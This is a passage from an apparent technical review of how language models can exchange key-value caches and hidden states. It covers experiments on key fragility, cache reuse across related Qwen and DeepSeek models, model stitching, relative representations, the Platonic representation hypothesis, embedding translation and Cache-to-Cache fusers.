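The controls changed the results a good deal. One trained component for selecting hidden states seemed to reach 67.7%, but it still scored 30.0% when given states from the wrong question. Another scored 45.4% with the right states and 6.9% with the wrong ones, so its score depended much more on the message. Deng and colleagues count the second result and treat the first as an artefact.

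### Why a nearly correct key can fail

In one experiment, Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's keys with the most similar ones from a bank of 6,000 that the receiver had produced while reading other texts. The receiver's score fell from 66.5% with its own exact keys to 0%, well below the floor. They repeated the test on seven models from three families, with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, and none scored above 0.8%.

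They attribute this to the softmax function, which makes keys compete for attention. Suppose the current token's query is (1, 8) and the text contains a right key and a wrong one. Leaving out the division by √d, the shares of attention are:

| | Right key | Wrong key | Scores | Attention to the right key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original keys | (10, 1) | (10, 0.5) | 18 and 14 | 98% |
| Only the right key moves | (10, 0) | (10, 0.5) | 10 and 14 | 2% |
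| Both keys move equally | (10, 0) | (10, −0.5) | 10 and 6 | 98% |

In the second row, the right key's new position has a cosine of 0.995 with its old one, yet the model attends almost entirely to the wrong token. In the third row the right key moves just as far, but the model's attention doesn't change, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and those stay the same. Small errors in values do less harm than small errors in keys. The model averages the values after it has set the attention weights, so a small error in a value causes only a small error in the output.

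It is unclear how close the substitute keys were to the true keys. Deng and colleagues give the cosine between them as 0.826 in one place and about 0.995 in another. The failure would be striking at 0.995, an angle of 6 degrees, but much less surprising at 0.826, an angle of 34 degrees. They also blended the receiver's keys with the substitutes in varying proportions, but the receiver's keys alone scored 18%, the floor, instead of 66.5%. The blending apparently started from the keys of the blanked passage, so it doesn't show how quickly a correct cache deteriorates.

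### Augmenting the cache and replacing the hidden state

The receiver did much better when it kept its own cache and also attended over the sender's. Between two copies of the same weights, this raised its score to 55.5% without any training. Deng and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters for the receiver's query, key and value matrices, which raised the score to 69.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the ceiling. When the sender had read the blanked passage too, the trained receiver scored 20.0%.

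For hidden states, replacement worked better than augmentation. Without training, Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's states at the missing words with the sender's at one layer. Accuracy rose to between 53.3% and 57.5%, depending on the layer. Up to layer 12 of 28, the controls stayed at or below the floor, but at layers 16 and 20 one of them scored over 40%, so the results for those two layers are less reliable. The experimenters also told the software where the missing words were, which an agent in a real system would not know.

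Replacement at layer 12 scored 56.7% over all 120 questions, which closes about two thirds of the gap between floor and ceiling. Deng and colleagues describe the layer-12 result as equal to the ceiling because both figures are 74.2%, but the two percentages have different denominators. The ceiling is 89 correct answers out of 120, while the layer-12 figure is 66 correct answers out of those 89 questions.

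They also estimate that hidden states have about 20 times as much room for error as keys. Accuracy held up when they disturbed the hidden states to a cosine of 0.90, but the substitute keys failed at about 0.995. The factor of 20 is the ratio of the distances from a perfect cosine of 1 (0.10 and 0.005). Measured as angles, the ratio is about 4.5 (26° and 6°). If the substitute keys' cosine was really 0.826, their failure would not show that keys are more fragile than hidden states.

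Hidden states may have another advantage, unrelated to softmax. When the software replaces a hidden state at layer 12, the receiver uses the new state to compute keys and values for the missing words at all later layers. Replacing cache entries at one layer leaves the entries at other layers still encoding a blank. Deng and colleagues found that replacing both keys and values at a single layer raised accuracy by at most 2.5 points, even though the sender had the same weights as the receiver.

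All the successful tests with hidden states used two copies of one model, so they don't show whether a receiver can read the hidden states of a different but related model. DroidSpeak is better evidence, because it let fine-tuned models start recomputing from each other's hidden states.

### Four versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B

Deng and colleagues did vary the sender for caches. They wanted one adapter that could read the cache of any agent in a group, instead of a separate one for each pair. They trained it on groups of four caches, only one of which contained the answer, all written by the receiver's own weights. They then gave the receiver caches from the instruction-tuned, code and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B without any further training. The results, in percent, were:

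| Who wrote the caches | Cosine with the receiver's cache | Relative difference | Accuracy | Gain over the stronger control, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's own weights | – | – | 55.0 | +31.0 | 21.9 to 40.1 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.9994 | 3.3 | 55.0 | +32.5 | 23.5 to 41.5 |
| Code version | 0.9933 | 17.0 | 13.0 | +3.0 | −3.2 to 9.2 |
| Mathematics version | 0.9810 | 43.3 | 10.0 | −0.5 | −6.4 to 5.4 |

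The adapter worked as well with the instruction-tuned model's caches as with the receiver's own. It did not detectably work with caches from the other two models, which left the receiver scoring below the 18% it gets without any message.

The developer's reports support the claim that all four models belong to one lineage. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that Qwen2.5-Math started from the weights of the Qwen2.5 base models and continued pretraining on over 1 trillion tokens of mathematical text. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the code models in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* as derived from Qwen2.5, with continued pretraining on over 5.5 trillion tokens. Sharing a base model is therefore not enough for this kind of reading.

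The amount of further training doesn't explain the order of the distances. The code model trained on more than five times as many tokens as the mathematics model, yet its cache is closer to the receiver's. The kind of text may matter more. According to Hui and colleagues, the code model's data was 70% code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics, and the general text came from Qwen2.5's own pretraining data. Deng and colleagues tested all the models on encyclopedia passages, and the general text may have kept the code model's processing of ordinary passages like these closer to the original model's. The mathematics model had no comparable share of general text.

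The mathematics model also rotates its keys by position with a different base frequency from the receiver's (10,000 instead of 1,000,000). Deng and colleagues made it use the receiver's frequency so that the keys would be comparable. It therefore read the passages with a position encoding it had not trained with, which may have damaged its cache. The code model didn't have this problem because Hui and colleagues had raised its base frequency to 1,000,000 in the last 300 billion tokens of pretraining.

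The results for the mathematics model also qualify Sweeney's finding that it largely kept its parent's coordinates. A coordinate can still match its counterpart in the parent while its values shift enough to disrupt attention. The cosines in the table may also overstate how similar the caches are. Two caches of equal magnitude with a cosine of 0.981 would differ by about 20%. The reported difference of 43.3% suggests that further training also changed the size of the entries.

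The test was difficult even when the caches came from the receiver's own weights. Without the adapter, the receiver scored 55.5% with one such cache but only 15.5% with four, apparently because it couldn't find the right one. Deng and colleagues did not test the receiver with a single cache from the code or mathematics model, or train an adapter on those models' caches. Their results therefore show how well an adapter for the receiver's own caches works on other models' caches, but do not rule out the receiver using the more distant ones under other conditions. They acknowledge that three related models are enough to show that compatibility falls off, but not exactly where.

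They also tried GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older model from EleutherAI, as a sender from outside the lineage. Its layers each store 2,048 numbers per token for keys and 2,048 for values, while the receiver's store 256 of each, so they fitted a projection from the sender's cache to the receiver's on 40 examples. The best trained version scored 8.0%, compared with 8.5% when the sender had not seen the answer. Hidden states from GPT-Neo did no better than the floor. This failure isn't good evidence about ancestry, because GPT-Neo also differs from Qwen in tokenizer, depth and cache size, and 40 examples are few for fitting such a projection.

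### Documents cached by a parent or sibling

Shi and colleagues compare ways of reusing cached documents, for instance in a system that looks up documents before answering a question. The same document may follow different texts each time, so the system caches each document separately and combines the caches later. A combined cache has two faults, even if the receiver computed it. Every document seems to start at the first position, and no document's entries contain information from the documents before it. Position alignment corrects the first fault by rotating the keys to their new positions, without recomputing anything.

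Shi and colleagues vary the weights separately from the combination of documents. In four of their six model pairs, a base model wrote the cache for its tuned version. In the other two, the models are siblings, descended from the same base. The models in one sibling pair have different developers. They are Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger model.

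With Qwen3-8B as the receiver and no correction at all, the F1 scores on HotpotQA and on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, were:

| Who wrote the cache | HotpotQA, text read in order | Qasper, text read in order | HotpotQA, documents cached separately | Qasper, documents cached separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.559 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.397 |
| Its base model | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.361 | 0.381 |
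| DeepSeek's sibling model | 0.527 | 0.410 | 0.315 | 0.344 |

When the sender had read the whole text in order, the receiver kept most of its score with either relative's cache, though the DeepSeek model's cache worked better. With separately cached documents, the base model's cache worked better. Which relative is more compatible therefore depends on how the system assembles the text.

With position alignment, switching from the receiver's own cache to a relative's lowered F1 by only 0.008 on average over the 18 combinations of six pairs and three datasets. The largest loss was 0.035, when Llama-3.1-8B's base model wrote the cache for its instruction-tuned version. The losses with DeepSeek's model were no larger. However, some receivers gained little even from their own cache, so switching could not lower their scores much. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B recovered only 3% of the benefit of the documents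 when it used its own separately cached and aligned entries. The results for CacheBlend, a method that recomputes about 15% of the tokens, are more informative because it recovered 44% of that benefit with Qwen3-8B's own cache. With CacheBlend, switching to a relative's cache made no statistically significant difference in any of the 18 tests.

As in the experiment with four Qwen models, trained adapters were less tolerant. KVPacket places a few trained tokens around each cached document and leaves the model itself unchanged. When Shi and colleagues trained these tokens on the receiver's own caches and then switched to a relative's, F1 fell significantly in 12 of the 18 tests, by up to 0.146. They then retrained the adapter for each of Qwen3-8B's two relatives, which took about 20 hours on one graphics processor per relative. After that, they found no significant difference from the original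 results with Qwen3-8B's own cache:

| Who wrote the cache | Adapter trained on | Qasper | MultiFieldQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B's caches | 0.407 | 0.401 | 0.447 |
| DeepSeek's sibling model | Qwen3-8B's caches | 0.340 | 0.292 | 0.248 |
| DeepSeek's sibling model | the sibling's caches | 0.398 | 0.374 | 0.497 |
| Base model | Qwen3-8B's caches | 0.369 | 0.347 | 0.467 |
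| Base model | the base model's caches | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.442 |

An adapter can evidently become so tuned to small details of the caches it trains on that it fails with a related model whose cache the receiver could otherwise use. Some of the failure with the code and mathematics models may have the same cause, and training an adapter on their caches would test this.

### Keys from another text and keys from a relative

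In experiments by Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B kept 85% to 98% of its score when another model's cache replaced its own for the entire text. DroidSpeak and the study of model updates also replaced whole caches, sometimes with little or no loss. These results are evidence against Deng and colleagues' conclusion that a receiver must always keep its own cache and add the other model's to it.

Deng and colleagues took their substitute keys from other texts, so each one belonged to a different word in a different context. There was no reason for the errors at different positions to be similar, and some would give a wrong key a higher score than the right one, as in the second row of the table of toy keys. By contrast, a related model that reads the same text produces a key for each of the same words in the same context. If its training has moved many of these keys in a similar way, the order of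 the scores can stay the same, as in the third row. A related model also supplies keys and values that belong together.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a shift common to all scores does no harm, but they did not measure whether related models' keys shift in this way. Their experiments show that keys from the wrong text fail. They do not show that a related model's cache must fail as a replacement, because the receiver always kept its own cache as well. Replacing the receiver's cache with the instruction-tuned model's cache in their missing-fact task would test this directly.

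They say their conjecture would be false if a receiver performed well with a substituted cache while behaving differently than it does with its own. The study of model updates seems to have found such a case in DeepSeek's base model, which could do the lookup task only with its tuned descendant's cache. The task was different, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule against substitution. However, DroidSpeak's heavy losses on HotpotQA show that substitution can fail even when the cache comes from a related model that read the same text.

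### A code model of uncertain parentage

Shi and colleagues also tested a cache from what they call a different pretraining run. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct was the sender, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which has the same architecture, was the receiver. With position alignment, F1 was lower than with the receiver's own cache by 0.165 on Qasper, 0.183 on MultiFieldQA and 0.214 on HotpotQA. When a sibling with the same architecture wrote the cache for this receiver, F1 fell by at most 0.035. Most other methods also did much worse with the code model's cache, by up to 0.320, but Shi and colleagues give no CacheBlend result for this pair.

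On HotpotQA, the receiver probably did worse in the test with the code model than it would have with no documents. Over the full set of questions, its own aligned cache raised F1 by only about 0.03 above its score without documents, much less than the 0.214 it lost in that test. On the other two datasets, its own cache raised F1 by about 0.21 and 0.26, so some benefit may have remained. These comparisons are rough because the test with the code model used only 100 questions per dataset.

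It is also uncertain whether the two models come from separate pretraining runs, and Shi and colleagues give no evidence that they do. The model card for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists the training stages as pretraining and post-training and names no parent model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Qwen-Coder* page lists a separate base model for the larger, 480-billion-parameter version, but Alibaba has not released that base model or documented its pretraining data. A separate base model could still have started from the weights of an earlier one.

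The amount of training doesn't settle whether Qwen3-Coder was pretrained from scratch either. The Decoder's *Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date* reports that Alibaba trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, also 70% code, and it was a continuation of Qwen2.5.

If Qwen3-Coder started from random weights, its poor results are evidence that related models have an advantage over unrelated models of the same shape. If it started from a Qwen3 base model, it is another example of long continued pretraining making a descendant's cache hard to use. Either way, sharing an architecture and tokenizer was not enough for good results. Sweeney's method of matching coordinates, which correctly identified the parent of one of DeepSeek's models, might distinguish the two possibilities, since the weights of both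 models are public.

A more informative comparison would use models with documented histories. PolyPythia, the set of small models used in the subliminal-learning experiments, includes models with the same architecture and tokenizer from separate pretraining runs. Researchers could measure how well one of these models uses another's cache, then how well it uses the caches of its own descendants, saved at regular intervals during continued pretraining. That would show whether a descendant's cache can become as hard to use as an unrelated model's, and after how much training.

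## Whether a linear map can join independently trained networks

Two models from separate pretraining runs may hold much the same information in different coordinates. If so, a receiver could use an unrelated sender's hidden states after a change of coordinates, fitted once for each pair of models. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the strong form of this claim, that every method of learning representations arrives at the same representation, up to some transformation. The fewer kinds of transformation one allows, the stronger the claim. In Sweeney's comparison of two Qwen models, a general linear map predicted one model's states from the other's far better than any reordering of neurons did. Rotations fall between these two, since they can mix coordinates but can't stretch the space.

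### Fitting a linear map and a rotation

The ridge regression that Heo and colleagues used for caches also works for hidden states. Let the rows of X be the sender's states and the rows of Y the receiver's for the same inputs, again with the means subtracted. Without the added term λ, the formula becomes ordinary least squares, which minimises the total squared difference between XW and Y:

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

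The orthogonal Procrustes method minimises the same difference but allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation U, a stretch D along the axes and another rotation Vᵀ (either rotation may include a reflection). The solution drops the stretch:

XᵀY = UDVᵀ, Q = UVᵀ

Suppose the receiver's space is the sender's turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees, so that the sender's state (a, b) corresponds to the receiver's (−b, a). We fit the map on two inputs and skip the subtraction of means:

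| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X (sender) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Y (receiver) | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| XᵀX | (4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| XᵀY | (0, 4) | (−1, 0) |
| W from least squares | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Q from Procrustes | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Both methods recover the 90-degree rotation, so they map a new state (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which is what the receiver would have computed for that input. Without the map, the receiver would get (3, 4), which is at right angles to the correct vector.

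The two methods give different maps when the spaces differ by more than a rotation. If the receiver's second state is (−3, 0) instead of (−1, 0), least squares fits both examples exactly, using a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−3, 0). Procrustes still returns the original rotation, so its prediction for the second state is off by 2. Least squares is right if the receiver really represents that direction three times as strongly. If the extra length is an accident of a small sample, the rotation will do better on new inputs.

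Accidental fits are a serious problem in high dimensions. If the hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, the matrix W has 16.8 million entries, and a rotation has about half as many degrees of freedom. With fewer examples than dimensions, least squares can normally fit any pairing exactly, even if the two models read unrelated texts. A good fit is therefore evidence only on inputs that weren't used to fit W.

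### Stitching image classifiers

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. They joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on pictures of places and kept good performance, according to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to ask how alike separately trained networks are. Let r be the sender's early layers, A the receiver, and A_{>ℓ} the receiver's layers after layer ℓ. The stitching penalty is

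penalty = min over s of error(A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ r) − error(A)

where s is the map between the two parts. Bansal and colleagues freeze both networks and train only s, using the receiver's own task. In image networks, s applies one linear map at every position in the picture, so it can mix channels but can't move information from one place to another. In transformers, it applies one linear map to every token.

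Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 that had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The pairs included ResNets of several widths and depths, a simpler convolutional network and a vision transformer. Stitching any pair at any layer raised error by at most about 3 points. Results were similar when the two networks shared no training images. On ImageNet, networks that had learned their features without labels could be stitched to one trained with labels, with error rising by up to about 5 points. As a control, they used an untrained network as the sender. This raised error a lot, especially at late layers, so the linear map wasn't solving the task by itself.

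This result is much better than the one from merging networks of ordinary width, where a clear barrier remained after reordering. Stitching is an easier test because the map can blend channels and has to work at only one junction, whereas averaging mixes the two networks at every layer.

Stitching can also improve the receiving network. Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, and the first network's error fell. Early layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but not the reverse. All these experiments used images.

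A low penalty doesn't mean that the stitched state resembles the one the receiver would have computed. Suppose the receiver's usual state describes an animal's species, pose and background, but the task is only to name the species. A map trained on that task can give every cat image the same typical cat state. The receiver then answers correctly, even though the state has lost the pose and background, which another task might need. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs of this in small ResNets. Stitches reached high accuracy when the sender's layer came later in its network than the receiver's layer did, even if the two were far apart. The researchers suspect that such stitches produce states that differ from the receiver's own but happen to give similar results.

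Fitting the map to the receiver's own states instead of to the task reduces this risk. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) calls this direct matching and compares it with task-trained stitching. Giving the stitch more freedom increases the risk. Bansal and colleagues report that fine-tuning the whole stitched network can make the results for a trained sender and a random one indistinguishable. The same concern applies to Interlat, whose receivers were trained on the messages they read.

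### Describing each state by its similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map for each pair. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then describe each state h(x) by its cosines with the same model's states for the m anchors:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_m)))

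In the rotation example, the two inputs used for fitting can serve as the anchors. The sender's state (3, 4) has cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with its anchors (2, 0) and (0, 1). The receiver's state (−4, 3) has the same cosines with its anchors (0, 2) and (−1, 0), so the two descriptions agree without any fitting. If the receiver's space were also stretched so that every first coordinate tripled, its cosines would be 0.24 and 0.97, and the descriptions would no longer agree. The method therefore assumes that separate training runs preserve angles, as Moschella and colleagues acknowledge.

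They first tested this on two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different text. For about 20,000 shared words, a word's raw vectors in the two sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. With 300 anchors, the relative vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.86, and a word's nearest match in the other set was usually the same word.

They then trained small text classifiers on the outputs of four pretrained encoders: two versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. After training, they swapped the encoders without adjusting anything. The table gives F1 scores in percent:

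| Test | Raw states, own encoder | Raw states, another encoder | Relative, own encoder | Relative, another encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (type of question) | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| DBpedia (topic) | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Amazon reviews, two classes | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| Amazon reviews, star rating | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

Raw states from another encoder were about as useful as guessing. Relative states stayed mostly useful, although the DBpedia score had a standard deviation of 21 points across runs. A classifier trained on English reviews also worked on Spanish reviews with a Spanish encoder (82.8%), but less well on Japanese reviews (65.7%).

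These encoders were pretrained separately, so the experiment is good evidence that the angles between texts are similar across unrelated models. But the receiving part was a small classifier that had been trained on cosines. An existing language model has never taken a list of cosines as input and couldn't use one without training. Relative representations are closer to the shared interface specification that Bagheri proposes.

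### Linear maps between language models

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) applies stitching to pairs of generative models. The models in each pair come from one family and were trained on the same data, but usually differ in size. One linear map goes from the smaller model's residual stream at one layer to the larger model's at another, and a second map goes back. The training loss covers each direction and the round trips, and the round-trip terms penalise a map that discards information the original model uses. The paper connects the pair of layers whose states are most strongly correlated.

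Next-token predictions after stitching were close to those of an intact model, but a linear stitch could not recover the larger model's full performance. Models of different sizes normally come from separate pretraining runs, so this suggests that a useful linear map doesn't require a common base model. However, shared training data may explain much of the result, which doesn't show whether a linear map would work between two developers' models. Even within a family, Heo and colleagues' linear maps between caches worked well for some pairs of models and badly for others.

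Comparing models that differ only in their random seed would separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of size. Theus and colleagues came close to this when they merged small language models with the help of a rotation, but a successful merge is only indirect evidence that one model can read the other's states. Researchers could test this directly with the PolyPythia models by fitting a map between two of them on one set of texts, then having one model complete the other's computation on new texts.

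### StateBridge and the difference between two maps

*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested linear maps for communication between agents, but all the agents in any one run had the same weights. The average score was 82.4% with an orthogonal map and 74.9% with ridge regression, which appears to favour rotations over general linear maps. The tests used Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and OLMo3-7B-Think. The paper leaves communication between different models to future work.

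StateBridge maps a model's last-layer states to its own input space, which LatentMAS also has to do. After one agent writes a message, StateBridge takes the last-layer hidden states of the final 64 tokens and the input vectors (embeddings) of the same tokens. It centres both sets and "whitens" them, rescaling each set so that it varies equally in all the directions it occupies. It then finds the Procrustes rotation from the hidden states to the embeddings and gives the rotated states the embeddings' original scale and mean.

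Last-layer states in Qwen3-4B are about 140 times as long as input embeddings, so the software shortens each mapped vector to the typical length of an embedding. It then moves the vector 30% of the way towards the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. The next agent receives the 64 resulting vectors in front of its prompt. In the four settings, this method raised the average score by 2.4 to 2.9 points over the best of three alternatives (a single agent, written messages and LatentMAS).

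The comparison of maps used Qwen3-4B:

| What the next agent receives | ARC-C (science) | MedQA (medicine) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MBPP+ (code) | HumanEval+ (code) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message, single agent | 89.2 | 47.7 | 82.4 | 63.5 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Written message | 90.0 | 65.3 | 89.8 | 69.8 | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| Orthogonal map | 93.7 | 70.3 | 89.8 | 75.9 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Ridge regression | 93.0 | 68.0 | 88.6 | 61.5 | 63.6 | 74.9 |
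| Random noise | 32.2 | 30.7 | 84.5 | 48.2 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

Nearly 90% of the difference between the two maps came from the programming tests. On the other three tests, ridge regression was only 0.7 to 2.3 points behind.

Peng and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. They prove that ridge regression turns every state into a blend of the 64 token embeddings. As the regularisation term shrinks, the result approaches the embeddings, so the message becomes plain text again. They argue that the rotation preserves the distances between the whitened hidden states, and so preserves the information that the tokens lack.

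This explanation has a weakness, because with very little regularisation the orthogonal map can also lead back to plain text. Whitening turns any three points that are not on a line into an equilateral triangle. In the same way, it makes 64 points in general position in Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions all equally far apart, so the rotation has no distinctive distances to preserve. If the token embeddings also end up equally spaced, the best rotation maps one set of points exactly onto the other, and restoring the scale and mean gives back the token embeddings. Repeated tokens, the small regularisation term in the whitening step, or fitting one map to many messages at once would change this, so it is unclear where the 7.5 points come from. Sending the plain embeddings of the last 64 tokens would be a useful comparison, but the published ablations don't include it.

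The noise control is also weak. With noise, the receiver scored 23 points below a single agent, so a higher score with the mapped vectors shows only that they are less harmful than noise. Using a message about a different question as the control, as in Zhang and Emu's audit of LatentMAS, would show more clearly how much the content matters.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks with different data, objectives and even types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This would give reason to expect that simple maps can join unrelated models, and that these maps will work better as models improve. They suggest three causes for the convergence. As a model has to handle more tasks, fewer representations work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there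 is one. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also derive the endpoint for an idealised world of discrete events, in which each picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. Consider a network f trained to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under some conditions, the inner product of its states for observations a and b becomes

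⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together and c is a constant. The probabilities depend only on the events, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant. Subtracting the means removes the constant. Two sets of vectors with identical inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection (after padding the shorter vectors with zeros), so in this world the Procrustes method would find a perfect map.

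Real models fall well short of these conditions. A sentence doesn't determine a picture, and the derivation covers a kind of training other than next-token prediction. Huh and colleagues also measured something weaker than equal inner products. For each input, they found the k nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the share that the two models had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which is fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment.

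Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the reported convergence is an artefact of size, because deeper and wider networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations are no more alike. To correct for this, they shuffle which states belong to the same input and measure the score two models would get by chance. After this correction, the convergence in global measures largely disappears. Inputs that are neighbours in one model still tend to be neighbours in another, but the distances between them do not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) lists the Procrustes distance among the measures whose upward trend fades. This removes one reason to expect a rotation to work better between larger models, though a fairly good map could still exist at every size.

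Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction in an October reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that the trend can vanish because Gröger and colleagues calibrate the maximum score over many pairs of layers, and they conclude that global convergence is still an open question. They also point out that the original evidence, neighbour overlap, is a much weaker form of agreement than the convergence the hypothesis claims.

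Other critics object to the idea itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but calls the Platonic version unmotivated, partly because a probability distribution over events isn't a representation that models could converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the measured alignment may reflect spurious correlations. For communication between models, it matters little whether the alignment reflects reality or only regularities in the training data, as long as it holds for the inputs they will exchange.

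### Translating text embeddings without matched texts

If models share enough structure, it should be possible to find a map between their spaces without examples of the same text in both. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The translator, vec2vec, is a nonlinear network, so its success shows that the spaces share structure but not that a linear map would be enough.

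For each model, vec2vec has one adapter into a common space and another back out. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors they can't distinguish. Other terms in the loss penalize differences between a vector and its translation to the other model's space and back, and changes in the inner products between texts' vectors. Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million texts per model, with no overlap between the two sets. Because adversarial training is unstable, they kept the best of several attempts.

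They then checked how often the translated vector was closer to the right text's vector than to any other among 8,192 texts. The ranges cover all pairs of five models:

| Architecture of the two models | Untranslated, search queries and encyclopedia text | Translated, same kind of text | Translated, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different (T5, BERT or RoBERTa) | 0% | 82–100% | 1–60% |
| Both BERT | 99–100% | 99–100% | 46–100% |

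The first row is strong evidence that models from different developers share structure, though the result holds less well on text unlike the training data. In the second row, the three BERT-based models needed no translation, as one would expect if their developers had fine-tuned the same released BERT weights. Jha and colleagues identify the models' architecture, but a shared architecture alone would not explain the result, because separately trained networks normally have different coordinates. The untranslated vectors for the same text still had average cosines of only 0.38 to 0.68, so matching them is much easier than substituting one for another.

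### Similar states that a receiver cannot use

The same experiments show that a high average similarity can be misleading. For translation from IBM's Granite model to GTE, a BERT-based model, Jha and colleagues' baseline produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the right ones, but it picked out the right text 0% of the time. The vec2vec translations averaged 0.87 and picked out the right text 95% of the time. Presumably most vectors in GTE's space point in roughly the same direction, so a translation can be close to the right vector and just as close to thousands of wrong ones.

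A fitted map can fail in a similar way. Suppose the receiver's state is (100a, b), where a and b are independent and each is 1 or −1. A map that reproduces the first number perfectly and always sets the second to zero has an R² of 0.9999, and its output has a cosine of 0.99995 with the true state. But if the receiver's next layer reads only b, the message is useless. These measures weight each direction by how much the states vary along it, not by how the receiver's later layers use it.

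Two networks can also be stitched together well when their centred kernel alignment is low. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 random, useless coordinates to a network's states lowers their alignment with another network's, yet a stitch can give those coordinates zero weight. In one CIFAR-10 comparison of a network trained with labels and one trained without, the alignment ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

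This mismatch between how well a map fits and how well the receiving model can use its output makes Sweeney's R² of 0.47 between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B hard to interpret. About half of the variation in one model's states can be predicted linearly from the other's, but R² doesn't measure whether the receiving model depends mainly on that half or on the rest.

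## Trained translators between the caches of different models

A map that predicts another model's states well on average may still miss what the receiving model needs. Researchers can instead train the map, or translator, on the receiver's answers, as in task-trained stitching, and leave both language models unchanged. Since late 2025, several groups have done this with key-value caches, mostly for models without a common base. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that training can replace shared ancestry, but a translator can also raise a receiver's score when the sender's message contributes nothing.

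### Cache-to-Cache

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) have both models process the same question, and they then use the sender's cache to modify the receiver's. To match the two models' tokens first, the software turns each of the receiver's tokens back into text and splits that text with the sender's tokenizer. If this gives several tokens, it keeps the longest. For example, if the sender's tokenizer splits the receiver's token "1989" into "198" and "9", the software pairs "1989" with "198".

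The layers are paired from the end, last with last, second-to-last with second-to-last, and so on. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers and Qwen3-0.6B has 28, so when Qwen2.5-0.5B sends to Qwen3-0.6B, the receiver's first four layers have no partner.

For each pair of layers, a neural network called a fuser takes both models' cache entries for a token, joins them end to end, and projects the result to the receiver's format. Another component scales this output separately for each attention head, depending on the input. A learned gate then decides whether the layer uses it. The new cache at the receiver's layer n is

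C′_n = C_n + g_n F_n(C_n, S_m)

where C_n is the receiver's own cache, S_m is the sender's cache at the paired layer, F_n is the scaled output of the fuser and g_n is the gate. The gate can take values between 0 and 1 during training, which lets gradient descent adjust it, but it ends up either open or closed.

This design depends on keeping the receiver's own cache in the sum. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with the sender's projected cache, accuracy on four multiple-choice tests averaged 20.7%, no better than guessing. Fusing the two caches and adding the result to the receiver's own raised accuracy to 44.9%, and the gates raised it to 48.0%.

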